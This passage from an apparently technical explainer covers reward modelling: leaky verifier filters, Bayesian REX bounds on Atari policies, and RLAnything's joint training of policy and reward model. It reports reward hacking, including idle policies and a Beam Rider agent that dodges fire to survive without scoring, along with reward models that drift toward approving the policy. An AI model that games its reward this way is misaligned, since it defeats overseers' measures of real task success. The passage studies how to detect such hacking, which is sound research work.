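They also tested a leaky filter. Letting in just 5% of the failed programs widened the gap between the agreement reward and real accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems didn't fall until the filter let in many more failed programs, so comparing the reward with real accuracy on the training tasks revealed the problem earlier than the test score did. Tracking the reward alone would not reveal such problems. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*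 (2026) notes that the reward can improve steadily while the tasks a model generates degenerate.

The equivalent for time-based ordering would be to drop any pair whose later rollout fails the check. This is easy for code and mathematics but much harder for stories.

### Many plausible rewards

Fitting a single reward hides how many others would match the same labels. Bayesian reward inference keeps a large sample of them and asks how a policy would do under each. In Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues first train a network to turn game screens into 64 features, then freeze it. The reward is a weighted sum of those features, and the probability of a set of weights $w$ is

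$$P(w \mid \text{labels}) \propto P(w)\prod_{\tau_j \succ \tau_i} \sigma\big(\beta\, w^T(\Phi_j - \Phi_i)\big),$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability before seeing the labels, $\Phi_i$ holds the feature totals of rollout $\tau_i$, and $\beta$ sets how far to trust the labels. A random walk that favours more probable weights generates the sample. Since the feature totals never change, 100,000 sets of weights take about five minutes on a laptop. A policy's predicted return under each set is $w^T\Phi_\pi$, and Brown and colleagues use the 5th percentile of these predictions as a cautious lower bound.

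In the two-feature example, suppose the round-one label is certain and weights of length 1 are otherwise equally likely to point in any direction. Under about 20% of the rewards that fit the label, round two made the agent worse, and the lower bound on the change is about −3. Adding round two's time-based label would remove this useful warning by ruling out exactly those rewards, including the true one. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds depend on accurate preferences.

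Even with correct rankings, the bound detected reward hacking only some of the time. Besides the Beam Rider and Breakout cases described earlier, it placed an idle policy below the weakest trained one in Enduro (−31.7 against 48.2) and Space Invaders (3.8 against 20.6). It failed badly in Seaquest, where the idle policy's bound was 842.5 and no trained policy's exceeded 25.4. After the researchers added one correctly ranked idle rollout, the idle policy's bound fell to −578.2.

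They also tested a policy that had learned to survive in Beam Rider by darting back and forth between the enemies' lines of fire. It scored about 2 points over 2,000 steps, and the method correctly gave this hack the lowest bound of the three policies. But the method ranked the other two in the wrong order, giving a bound of 38.1 to the policy that scored 649 and 19.5 to the one that scored 2,135.

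A simple ensemble of five T-REX networks did surprisingly well by comparison. Its average prediction was lowest for the idle policy in all five games, including Seaquest. But in Breakout and Seaquest it ranked the weakest trained policy above better ones, so it was less useful for choosing between policies that actually played.

### Training the policy and the reward model together

If the reward model keeps learning during training, it can adapt to new behaviour, but it can also learn to approve of whatever the policy does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, prevent this by tying both to a program that checks whether the agent completed its task. The outcome $O$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The reward model gives three separate verdicts $S_j$ on each step, also 1 or −1. The policy's reward for the step is

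$$R = O + \lambda \bar S,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average verdict and $\lambda$ here sets its weight. Each verdict then earns the reward model $R \times S_j$.

Suppose the agent fails, but two of three verdicts approve of one of its steps, so that $\bar S = 1/3$. The step's reward is $-2/3$ with $\lambda = 1$, so training discourages the approving verdicts, but it is $+1/3$ with $\lambda = 4$, so training encourages them. With $\lambda = 1$, unanimous verdicts can cancel the outcome but never reverse it.

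In a text-based game about household tasks, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 in the reward model's training lowered its accuracy at predicting success from 62.4% to 60.2%. Its accuracy at judging individual steps rose from 55.5% to 57.4%, though a stronger language model supplied the correct answers. In the main experiment on the same game, the policy's success rate rose from 39.0% to 51.1% with a fixed reward model and to 55.6% when the reward model trained too. The success rate reached 60.2% when task difficulty was also adjusted.

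Wang and colleagues also trained policies on the improved reward model's verdicts alone, and these did better than policies trained only on outcomes. But the reward model had become reliable by training against the outside check, so this result doesn't show that the check is unnecessary. Even with the check in place, a mistake that the reward model makes every time goes uncorrected, because the method compares the three verdicts on a step with one another and the reward model learns nothing from the step when all three are the same.
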